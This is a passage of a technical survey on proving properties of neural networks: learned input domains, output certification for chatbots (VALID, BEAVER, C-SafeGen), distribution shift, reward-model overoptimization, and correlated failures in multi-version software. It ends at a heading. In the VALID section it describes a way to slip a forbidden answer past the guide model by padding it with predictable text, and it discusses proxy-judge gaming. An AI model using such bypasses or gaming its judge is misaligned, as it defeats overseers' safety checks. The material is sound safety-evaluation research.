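Wu and colleagues also directly compared sampling and proof on a learned domain. They trained digit classifiers with several methods and measured their accuracy on sheared digits from the generator. Two classifiers had almost the same accuracy, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% of the test digits with the first and 73.8% with the second. Some of this difference may come from the time limit, since an image without a proof does not necessarily have a counterexample.

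Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the generator captures real changes, and that the conditions in Wong and Kolter's theorem may not hold in practice. They want people to check both the generated changes and the counterexamples. Checking counterexamples can reveal unrealistic images in the domain but not missing ones, because the solver can only return images that the generator can produce. To find missing images, people would have to compare the generator's output with new photographs of foggy streets.

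### Domains with a stated probability

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) defines the domain with a flow model, a network that turns latent numbers into an image and can also run backwards, from any image to its latent numbers. The model has as many latent numbers as the image has pixels, and it assigns a probability density to every image. The engineers choose a share *q*, and the domain consists of the highest-density images that together make up a share *q* of the model's probability. Abu Zaid and colleagues designed the network so that this domain corresponds to all lists of latent numbers whose absolute values add up to at most some radius, a shape that a verifier can handle with linear constraints.

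They trained one flow model per digit on 10 × 10 pixel images and checked a confidence property like the one Xie and colleagues used. The counterexamples were noise without the flow model but looked like sevens and eights with a domain of *q* = 1%. Autoencoders give similar pictures, as Abu Zaid and colleagues note, but do not let engineers set the probability of the domain.

A flow model also removes the problem with the thin surface. Its domain has the full 100 dimensions, so a real digit can lie inside it without an added margin. Checking whether it does takes one backward run instead of a search for the closest generated image. However, the verifier must handle 100 input variables instead of four. When Abu Zaid and colleagues proved that a classifier labels every image in a region as a zero, they used only part of the 1% domain because the verification method could not handle the full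 shape. As they enlarged the region, the solver Marabou reached its 200-second limit at a size that abstract interpretation, a less precise method, verified in 20 milliseconds.

By definition, 99% of the digits that the model would draw at random lie outside a domain with *q* = 1%. If the 100 latent numbers follow independent Laplace distributions, raising *q* to 99% multiplies the domain's radius by only 1.6 but its volume by about 10²⁰, because the latent space has 100 dimensions.

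The share *q* is also a probability under the model, not the probability of meeting an image on the road. If the training data contains no signs under snow, the model may give such images a very low density, and a domain with *q* = 99% could exclude all of them. The coverage claim therefore depends on the share of new photographs whose density is above the threshold, which is easy to measure.

### Patterns inside the network

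In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) define the domain using the network being verified, instead of a separate model as in the approaches above. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is above zero and inactive otherwise. For each class, they record a *neural activation pattern*, which lists the neurons that are active for at least a fraction δ of the class's training images and those that are inactive for at least that fraction. The domain is all images that produce this pattern, and the verifier must prove that the network assigns them all to the class.

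Their motivation is that small regions around training images miss almost all other images. In one example, changing each pixel of a training image by at most 0.2 can make the network mistake a one for an eight, so any provable region around that image must be smaller than that. But one test image lies much further away, even though this is its nearest training image. On the MNIST digits, such regions covered none of the test images, whereas a provable pattern covered up to 84%.

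The 84% is a best case. The value of δ determines how many images follow the patterns, as counts on the 10,000 test digits show:

| δ | Test digits that follow the pattern of their own class | Test digits that follow the pattern of another class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. At δ = 0.99, the proportion of images that match ranges from 71% for eights to 84% for ones, and is 78% overall. The coverage claim rests on these sampled percentages, which apply only to digits like those in the test set.

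If the verifier proves that every image with the pattern for "one" gets the label "one", then any seven with this pattern will get the wrong label. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is officially labeled seven but follows the proven pattern for one. They present it as an example of imperfect data, and the official label may well be wrong. The proof can't be used to check this, because it only establishes which label the network gives.

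A more serious concern is that the domain depends on the network being verified. Suppose we record the pattern that *f* produces on most images of stop signs and then prove that *f* brakes whenever that pattern occurs. A sign that *f* fails to recognise will probably produce a different pattern and so fall outside the domain, where the proof does not count it as a failure. The images outside the domain are therefore likely to include most of the signs that *f* misses, so 84% coverage gives no assurance about the remaining 16%. The proof does add a guarantee that *f* brakes for every image with the pattern, including any that an attacker has constructed to get a different answer.

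### Five measurements instead of an image

The input domain for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, is a range for each of its five measurements, so it does not have to be learned. Every combination of values within these ranges is a situation that a person can describe. Engineers still need evidence that the sensors measure correctly, but they do not have to sample encounters to find out where the domain ends.

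With so few dimensions, one can see how much a pattern leaves out. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* with a head-on encounter and the irregular region where the right advice is a weak left turn. Small boxes around three reference points cover 4.23% of the region. A pattern learned from the same three points covers 10.61%, and one learned from all points in the region covers 26.36%. Removing neurons that the proof does not need raises coverage to 32.43%. Even the best pattern here misses about two thirds of the region, which the engineers could instead divide into boxes and verify piece by piece.

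The runway example lies between these cases. The ranges of *p* and θ are physical, and only the two latent numbers come from training. Engineers could build the car's domain in the same way, with ranges for the distance to the sign, its angle and the height of the sun, and use a generator only for the rest of the scene. Anyone could then see from the physical ranges that the proof stops at, say, 60 metres from the sign. To learn whether the generator can draw a sign half covered by snow, which the latent ranges don't show, somebody has to photograph such signs and measure how closely the generator can reproduce them.

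## Guarantees over all prompts when a model judges the output

A chatbot for health advice should not help anyone commit tax fraud. Users can type anything, including strings of symbols optimised to get past its refusals, so a useful guarantee has to cover every prompt. Today's verifiers cannot prove such a guarantee for a language model with billions of parameters. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead change the chatbot so that a limit on its answers holds by construction. A second trained model checks every answer while the chatbot runs, much as the car could run the detector *g* itself.

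The guarantee divides all possible answers into three sets. The target domain contains answers on the chatbot's intended topic, in this example health. The forbidden set *F* contains off-topic answers that could do harm or that people have a reason to extract, such as a recipe for tax fraud. A love poem may also belong in *F*, because users who want free poetry would raise the deployer's costs. The remaining answers, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times, are off-topic but harmless, and the guarantee does not cover them.

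### A guide that never reads the prompt

The method, VALID, uses two language models. *L* is large and capable. *G*, the *guide model*, is small and trained from scratch only on text from the target domain. Both models can compute an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). A guide trained only on medical text gives instructions for tax fraud a very low probability.

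For a prompt *x*, the system works as follows:

1. *L* draws an answer *y* with *N* tokens.
2. The system computes *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability of the answer after this prompt, and *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide gives the answer alone.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, the system returns *y*. Otherwise it discards *y* and starts again. After *T* failed tries it abstains.

The threshold *k* limits how far the two models' probabilities may differ per token. With *k* = 2, *L* may give each token, on average, at most four times the probability that *G* gives it.

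Let *M* be the whole system. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt *x* and every answer *y*,

> *M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The proof has two cases. If the check rejects *y* for this prompt, *M* never returns it, and the bound holds trivially. If the check accepts *y*, then *L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). Each try draws *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*), and there are at most *T* tries, so multiplying by *T* gives the bound. Its right-hand side does not contain *x*, so the bound is the same for every prompt.

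The following example uses 20-token answers, *k* = 2, *T* = 1, and token probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

| | Health answer | Tax-fraud answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability per token under *L* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token under *G* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token (at most 4 allowed) | 2 | 10 |
| Check | accepts | rejects |
| Limit for every prompt | (4 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ | (4 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

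Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes *L* certain to produce the tax-fraud answer. The ratio is then 100 per token, so the check still rejects the answer. To get it accepted, the attacker needs a prompt that lowers its probability under *L* to at most 0.04 per token. *L* then produces the whole answer with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁸.

The design's main merit is that *G* receives only the answer. If a guardrail reads the whole conversation, an attacker can mislead it with text in the prompt. With VALID, the prompt can affect *G* only through the answer *L* writes.

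The missing context also causes false acceptances. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the guide may also accept that answer when someone asks how often to shower. They also expect that a small guide often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on topic but probably cannot align it. For example, it might not stop a health chatbot from recommending ten times the right dose, because that answer is still on topic.

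### From one answer to a trillion

Anyone can compute the limit for an answer they can write down, but the deployer wants to know about all of *F*. Emde and colleagues call a system ε-domain-certified if the limit is at most ε for every answer in *F*. Nobody can list *F*, so in practice they use a finite dataset of off-topic answers. The guarantee therefore covers every prompt but only a sample of the forbidden answers.

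If 3,000 answers drawn at random from a collection all have limits below ε, the 3/*n* bound gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the collection has a limit of ε or more. But an attacker can aim for an answer unlike any in the collection. They could, for example, ask *L* to write 51 tokens of very predictable text before the tax-fraud answer. If *G* gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, the limit for the combined answer is above 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. If *L* is also nearly certain to write the combined answer, the check accepts it. Emde and colleagues found such text in the newsgroup data, where endless repetitions of "Nanaimo British Columbia" were among the most probable sequences under both models. They discuss a similar attack, in which the prompt asks for a string to which *G* assigns a high probability, and consider it difficult because the attacker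 learns only whether an answer passes the check.

Even a certificate for all of *F* would leave a larger gap, because it limits each answer separately. Suppose no forbidden answer has a probability above one in a billion, and there are a trillion forbidden answers. Their limits add up to

> 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000

A probability is never above 1, so this sum does not limit the total. The chatbot could explain tax fraud every time, choosing among a trillion wordings with a probability of 10⁻¹² each, and the probability of each wording would be a thousandth of the limit. An answer need not be long to have that many wordings, since two interchangeable words at each of 40 positions give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

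Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over *F* is intractable, so they certify the worst single answer. But one of their examples reads like a limit on the total. For a deployer who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate an answer from the off-topic dataset once a year, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Over the year's roughly 315 million requests, this ε allows any one answer about 0.3 times, and so allows about 300 answers in total from a dataset of 1,000. The real number may be far lower, since most answers have much smaller limits than the worst one. The deployer can find a better bound for the dataset by adding up the individual limits.

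The bound does give a limit on the total if we add up both sides over all forbidden answers with *N* tokens:

> P(*M* gives a forbidden answer of length *N*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · P(*G* generates one)

This doesn't require a list of *F*, but it does require *G* to generate forbidden answers very rarely. With *k* = 2, *N* = 20 and one try, the factor is about 10¹². To keep the total below one in a thousand, *G* must generate forbidden answers of this length with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Confirming that by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ answers from *G*, none of them forbidden. For 100 tokens, the factor is about 10⁶⁰.

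A fixed threshold on the ratio would remove the dependence on length, but it would also reject long answers like the health answer in the example. *L* gives that answer twice the probability per token that *G* does, so the ratio doubles with each token, and a threshold of about a million would reject every such answer longer than 20 tokens.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) limits the total differently, by combining several models. In its introductory version, each answer's probability is proportional to the median of the probabilities that the models give it. If a majority of the models are safe, the probability of any unsafe set is at most the sum of the safe models' own probabilities for it, divided by a measure of how much those models overlap. For example, if two of three models are safe, each gives unsafe answers with a probability of one in a million, and their overlap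 is 0.5, the limit is four in a million. This method doesn't require a definition of the unsafe set, but it does require a justification for believing that most of the models are safe. No one knows how to sample efficiently from this median, so the main algorithm uses a different procedure that sometimes abstains.

### Plays, newsgroups and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three target domains.

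| Target domain | *L* | Parameters of *G* | Off-topic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer-science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | the same text and other newsgroups |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | answers to questions on other topics |

They first chose *k* so that the check rejected 10% of good in-domain answers. With this *k*, 95% of the off-topic answers in all three domains had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, the median limit was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that *L* gave the same answer after an ordinary prompt.

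Those answers came from datasets. For off-topic answers that *L* generated itself, the median was even better, at 33 orders of magnitude, but the spread was much wider. For a tenth of them, the limit was at least eight orders of magnitude above the probability *L* gave the answer. VALID still limits the probability of these answers for every prompt, which *L* alone does not, but the limit may be too high to be useful.

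The domain certificate depends on the answer with the highest limit in the dataset, so it is much weaker than the typical limit. For medical questions, Emde and colleagues reached ε = 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15% of good answers. Short answers tend to have higher limits. In the 20-token example, the tax-fraud answer has a limit of 10⁻²⁸, but with only three such tokens the limit is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Some short answers also fit several topics. For example, "10 million people every year" could be about geography or a disease. Emde and colleagues removed such unclear cases from the off-topic data.

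They also measured how useful the chatbot remained. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, they counted a question as correct only if *L* chose the right option and the check accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. On medical exam questions from MMLU, another benchmark, it fell from 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate is worthless, to 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The guide *G* was trained on PubMedQA, and exam answers look different. A guide therefore has to be trained on text covering the whole target domain, or the chatbot will refuse legitimate questions.

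With five tries instead of one (*T* = 5 rather than *T* = 1), the system rejected roughly half as many good answers at most thresholds, while the limit rose only by a factor of five.

### All the answers to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes the total probability that VALID leaves open, one prompt at a time. Its verifier uses an *oracle*, a program that accepts or rejects each finished answer. The oracle can be a text search, a set of rules or a trained classifier, as long as it always gives the same answer the same verdict.

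BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. One run of the language model on a partial answer gives the probability of every possible next token. Suppose the finished answers that the oracle accepts so far have a total probability of 0.4, and those it rejects have 0.1. The other 0.5 belongs to answers that BEAVER has not resolved, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.4 and 0.9. BEAVER always continues with the most probable unresolved answer, and the interval is valid whenever BEAVER stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all answers above a given probability in fewer runs.

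The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Only the toxicity task used a trained model, the classifier Detoxify, to judge the answers. A prompt was labeled risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was certain to be below 90%, and safe if it was certain to be at least 90%.

On the toxicity task, BEAVER classified Gemma-3-12B as risky on 281 prompts and safe on one. Its interval for the probability of a non-toxic answer averaged 3% to 32%. A sampling method that also had to give certain bounds, and so could count only the probability of the distinct answers it drew, classified 52 prompts as risky, and its interval averaged 2% to 95%. The comparison favours BEAVER, because sampling is normally used with a confidence level instead of certainty. The sampling method could use up to 2,500 runs per prompt, enough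 for 78 answers of 32 tokens. That many answers would estimate the probability to within about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The intervals are also too wide to show that failures are rare. For Qwen3-4B, the average interval was 68% to 91%, so BEAVER left more than a fifth of the probability unresolved. At this width, BEAVER can show that a model often gives toxic answers, but not that it does so less than once in a million times. The answers had at most 16 or 32 tokens. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches that limit as finished, so the result does not cover anything the model would have written afterwards.

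BEAVER estimates the share of prompts that are risky and makes no claim about all prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from combinations of requests and adversarial instructions, then calculated a confidence interval for that share. For toxicity, the share was at least 83% for three of the models, with 95% confidence. Unlike VALID, which covers every prompt but relies on a sample of answers, BEAVER samples only the prompts and covers the answers, apart from the unresolved part.

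Wadhwa and colleagues argue that if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is too, because benchmarks use the same oracles. This is true of tests scored by Detoxify, but not of tests scored with human labels. BEAVER makes the oracle's mistakes easier to find because it lists the most probable answers. If 50 accepted answers have a total probability of 60%, people can read all 50 and check whether the oracle was right to accept them.

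The oracle must also be applied to the right text. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people often judge their safety by that chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two such models on code and looked at the chains in which the drafted code passed the oracle. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky for 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other.

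Two related methods cover less. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most probable tokens at each step and compute exact results for those. Keeping 90% of the probability at each of ten steps leaves only 35% at the end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the search towards harmful answers and derives a lower bound on their total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues object that such a bound can show a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

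### An average score with a confidence level

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a sample of prompts to bound the average risk of a chatbot's answers, so it does not cover all prompts or all answers. A guardrail model, such as Llama Guard 3, reads each prompt and answer and gives the probability that the answer is safe. The risk of an answer is 1 minus this probability. Kang, Chen and Li average the risks over the sample and calculate an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence. For example, if the average over 1,000 independent prompts is 0.05, the limit is about 0.07 with 95% confidence.

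The paper's theorem states this limit for the risk of a single answer. But its proof uses inequalities about the average of a sample, so it supports only a limit on the average risk. That average can be 0.05 even if one answer in twenty has a risk of 1.

The same guardrail also controls the chatbot's output by checking the text so far each time the chatbot completes a claim. If the risk is too high, the chatbot writes the claim again. Kang and colleagues tested this on two collections of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. The guardrail had the lowest risk of the methods they compared, and in a test with a target of 0.10, every measured average was below the target. Each answer took about 7 seconds, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40.

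But using one guardrail for both jobs hides the harmful answers it misses. Suppose a simpler system discards every answer the guardrail flags and tries again. The guardrail misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a good one.

| Harmful answers before filtering | Harmful answers after filtering | Share flagged after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 47% | 0% |

In the second row, an attack has made 90% of the original answers harmful. Almost half of the answers that reach the user are still harmful, but a test that uses the same guardrail detects none of them. Scoring the final answers with a different guardrail would help if the two make different mistakes.

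Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality, and that new kinds of prompts or attacks after release can compromise it. An attacker also has more opportunity to influence the result than under VALID, because the guardrail reads the prompt.

### What a deployer can claim

| | Exhaustive | Sampled | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain certification | all prompts, for each given answer | forbidden answers | guide model *G* |
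| BEAVER | answers to one prompt, up to a maximum length and except for the unresolved part | prompts | the oracle, if it is a classifier |
| C-SafeGen | nothing | prompts and the answers to them | guardrail model |

With domain certification, the deployer of the health chatbot can claim that no prompt produces a particular tax-fraud text with probability above, say, 10⁻¹⁰. This holds even if *G* is badly trained, because the deployer can compute *G*(*y*) for that text directly. To claim that no prompt gets the chatbot to explain tax fraud in any wording, the deployer needs evidence that the total probability *G* assigns to all such wordings is tiny. The experiments do not measure this total.

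BEAVER supports a claim such as "after this prompt, Detoxify accepts the first 32 tokens with a probability between 68% and 91%". This supports a claim about what people consider toxic only if Detoxify is right about the answers the language model is likely to give after that prompt. The deployer can call a prompt safe only if Detoxify rejects the toxic answers, and risky only if the answers it rejects are in fact toxic.

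C-SafeGen supports a claim about the average score on prompts like those in the sample. The guardrail has to be right about the answers that remain after it has removed everything it recognised as harmful. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of its accuracy on those answers, so people still need to label answers from the finished chatbot.

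## Shifted inputs, attackers and systems trained to pass

On the roads where the engineers measured *g*, a proof of the stop-sign rule lowered the limit on missed signs only from 2.03% to 2%. But cars also drive where nobody tested them, people tamper with signs, and manufacturers train networks until the verifier accepts them. Each of these can make a test worthless and can also change how often *g* is wrong.

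### New roads, new error rates

Both limits grow by the factor *w* from the earlier calculation, the most by which any image of a stop sign becomes more probable on the new roads:

> without a proof: *w* × (2% + 0.03%)
>
> with a proof: *w* × 2%

With *w* = 10, the limit is 20.3% for testing and 20% for the proof. The proof still sets the violation rate to zero, and its advantage has grown from 0.03 to 0.3 percentage points, but nearly all of the limit still comes from *g*.

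A proof helps more if the engineers measure *g* again on the new roads. If *g* misses 5% of signs there, every *f* with a proof misses at most 5%. Without a proof, the engineers would have to run each *f* against *g* again on new images, which takes little work because the images need no labels.

There is evidence that the error rate of a trained specification that judges text often changes when its inputs shift, but there are few figures for how much. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applied significance tests to reward models under ten kinds of perturbed input. On chat prompts, nine of these models each showed a significant effect for at least six of the ten kinds. Two showed one for all ten, and both belong to a newer series whose predecessors showed effects for six to eight. A significant effect may still be small, so these results can't be converted into a rate of false acceptances.

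*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports how often several reward models pick the answer people preferred. On one collection of human comparisons, an older model trained on that collection matched the human choice 74.6% of the time, while a model described as among the top ten for chat matched it only 65.0% of the time. The two models differ in more than their training data, so shift may not explain the whole gap. But a good ranking elsewhere didn't guarantee a low error rate on this collection.

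Prompts also shift between groups of people. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained language models on prompts from one period, user group or region, tested them on prompts from another, and compared their answers with those of a model trained on matching prompts. When the user group or region changed, the mismatched model lost 88% of the comparisons and won 1 or 2%. When the period changed, it lost 44% and won 37%. These models wrote answers rather than judging them, so the results are only indirect evidence about specifications.

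Engineers can measure accuracy under some shifts without new labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) had a language model paraphrase all the answers in a labelled test set, or translate them into French or Spanish, then measured reward models' accuracy on the new versions. The human preferences remain valid as long as the meaning doesn't change. Similarly, engineers could add artificial snow to labelled photographs of stop signs and count how many *g* still detects, though they would need new photographs to test it on real snow.

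### An attacker who chooses the image

An attacker needs only one failure, so a bound on the rate of random failures gives no protection. After a proof, the attacker needs an image of a sign that both networks miss, or an image outside the domain. How much harder this is depends on how easy *g* is to fool.

Networks share many of their weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a small change designed to make one network misclassify an image can also fool a network trained on different data, and later researchers found the same across architectures. Suppose a third of the images that an attacker prepares against *f* also fool *g*. If the images succeed independently, an attacker who prepares ten has a 98% chance of fooling both networks with at least one.

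If *g* is public, an attacker can privately test each image on both networks. Keeping *g* secret therefore has some value against an attacker, although it's a weak defence if images that work against one network also work against another. Publishing *g* doesn't weaken the earlier limit on random misses, which holds even if manufacturers train against *g*.

The result changes if somebody also proves that *g* is robust. If a verifier shows that *g* outputs yes on every image within a distance ε of a photograph of a stop sign, and the rule is also proved on all those images, then *f* must brake on all of them. If both proofs succeed for 90% of labelled signs, an attacker who can change an image by at most ε can defeat *f* on at most 10% of signs, give or take the sampling error.

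The engineers could instead prove directly that *f* brakes on every image within ε of those same photographs. That proof involves only one network, and nobody has to trust *g*. Using *g* makes sense mainly when many manufacturers have already proved the rule over a wide domain and can share one robustness proof. Neither approach covers an attacker who puts a large sticker on the sign, since that changes the image by far more than ε.

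When Robey trained image classifiers with different weights on robustness, more weight improved accuracy on attacked images but reduced it on ordinary ones. A robust *g* might therefore miss 3% of ordinary signs instead of 2%, which would raise the limit for every *f* that relies on it.

The attacker has less power if the specification doesn't receive the input, as with the guide model that scores a chatbot's answer without reading the prompt. The limit on a given answer then holds for every prompt, which testing sampled prompts can't establish.

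### Trained until the specification accepts

So far, *f* has been a fixed network. In practice, manufacturers will train or select *f* so that the proof succeeds, which changes the kinds of errors *f* makes.

In the earlier example, the original *f* misses 1% of signs. Retraining it until it copies *g* raises the rate of false acceptances from the 0.02% measured beforehand to 2%.

Selection can do this without any retraining. Imagine 1,000 candidate networks, of which 989 resemble the original *f*, ten have become copies of *g*, and one misses only 0.02% of signs because it detects everything *g* detects and more. Only the last eleven pass the proof. On average, they miss

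> (10 × 2% + 1 × 0.02%) / 11 ≈ 1.8%

of signs, compared with 1% for the candidates that failed. With these invented numbers, the manufacturer would do better to pick a network without a certificate. A small set of human labels would identify the best of the eleven.

The damage is limited with a detector, because false acceptances on unchanged roads can't exceed its 2% miss rate, but there is no such limit with a model that judges outputs.

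Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for language models. Using human judgements would have required a great many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

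They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores from the proxy change the language model itself. The distance *d* from the original model is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed

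> best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
>
> reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise at first and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

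Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Part of the gap between the two scores arises because the answers with the highest proxy scores tend to be ones whose scores were raised by noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each point gained on the proxy adds only half a point to the gold score on average. But this effect alone never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but stops being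 true when answers become very long.

The experiment uses a gold model in place of human labellers, so it leaves out the mistakes labellers make. Gao and colleagues also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Later work found a similar curve in methods that skip the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

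The theorem by Fluri and colleagues already showed that a low error on the reward model's data does not guarantee a good system. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given number of labels can support. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, people have compared *M* pairs of answers, and a share *p* of all answers suits any given prompt. If *K* is the largest divergence allowed, then

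> real improvement ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

The second term comes from the limited number of suitable answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of them suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each could only pick the best, and the best of *m* normally distributed values lies roughly σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. With *p* = 1%, 300,000 comparisons limit the improvement to 4.2σ, and 3 million raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

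They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact curve.

A proof that a judge accepts every answer sets no limit on *K*. Developers may have to train the system very far from where it started before the last counterexample disappears. Training past the point that the labels support can still raise the judge's score, but it can't improve the answers. Aouad and colleagues also cite Skalse and colleagues (2022), who showed that, apart from trivial cases, a reward function that no amount of optimisation can exploit must rank all systems exactly as the true reward does.

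### When a failed proof leads to retraining

One could therefore argue that attempting a proof makes matters worse. Each time the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample, the engineers retrain *f*, and *f* moves closer to *g*. Held-out human labels don't affect *f*.

This objection seems right for judges of outputs. A solver finds every remaining case where the system disagrees with the judge, including those where the judge is wrong, and training removes them all. This pushes the system to fit the judge more strongly than choosing the best of 60,000 answers did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

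For the car, it's partly right. Every counterexample to the stop-sign rule is an image on which *g* outputs yes, so people can look at it and repair *g* if no sign is there. But the solver never returns an image of a sign that *g* misses. After several rounds, the engineers may have retrained *f* on thousands of signs that *g* detects and none that *g* misses. *f* may then get worse at detecting the signs *g* misses without anyone noticing.

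The engineers can prevent this by including signs that *g* missed in every round of training. They should also hold out other signs that *g* missed for testing. Suppose *g* misses 200 of 10,000 labelled signs and the original *f* misses 2 of these 200. If the retrained *f* misses 40 of them, false acceptances have risen from 0.02% to 0.4% of the 10,000 signs, even if the proof now succeeds.

If the engineers retrain *f* because of those 40 misses, they need new signs for the next test, since the old labels no longer give an unbiased test of *f* once they have influenced its training.

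Developers of language models can reduce the pressure by updating the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model in *k* equal stages adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. But after each update, developers have to repeat any earlier proof. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking whether a trained system also improves on independent tests, and watching for answers whose unusually high scores have little support from other evidence.

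### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Even without retraining, *f* and *g* may fail on the same images. Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams independently write versions of the same program. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs will fail together once in a million runs only if their failures are independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same written requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

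Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 inputs on which at least two programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

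Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain them. Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so those 37 failures would be hard to find by comparing the two programs.

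Many engineers had hoped to test programs by running two versions on large numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever both agreed. This would save them the work of finding the right answer. Testing *f* against *g* on unlabelled images makes the same assumption.

The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It drew strong enough criticism that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

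### Language models that make the same mistakes

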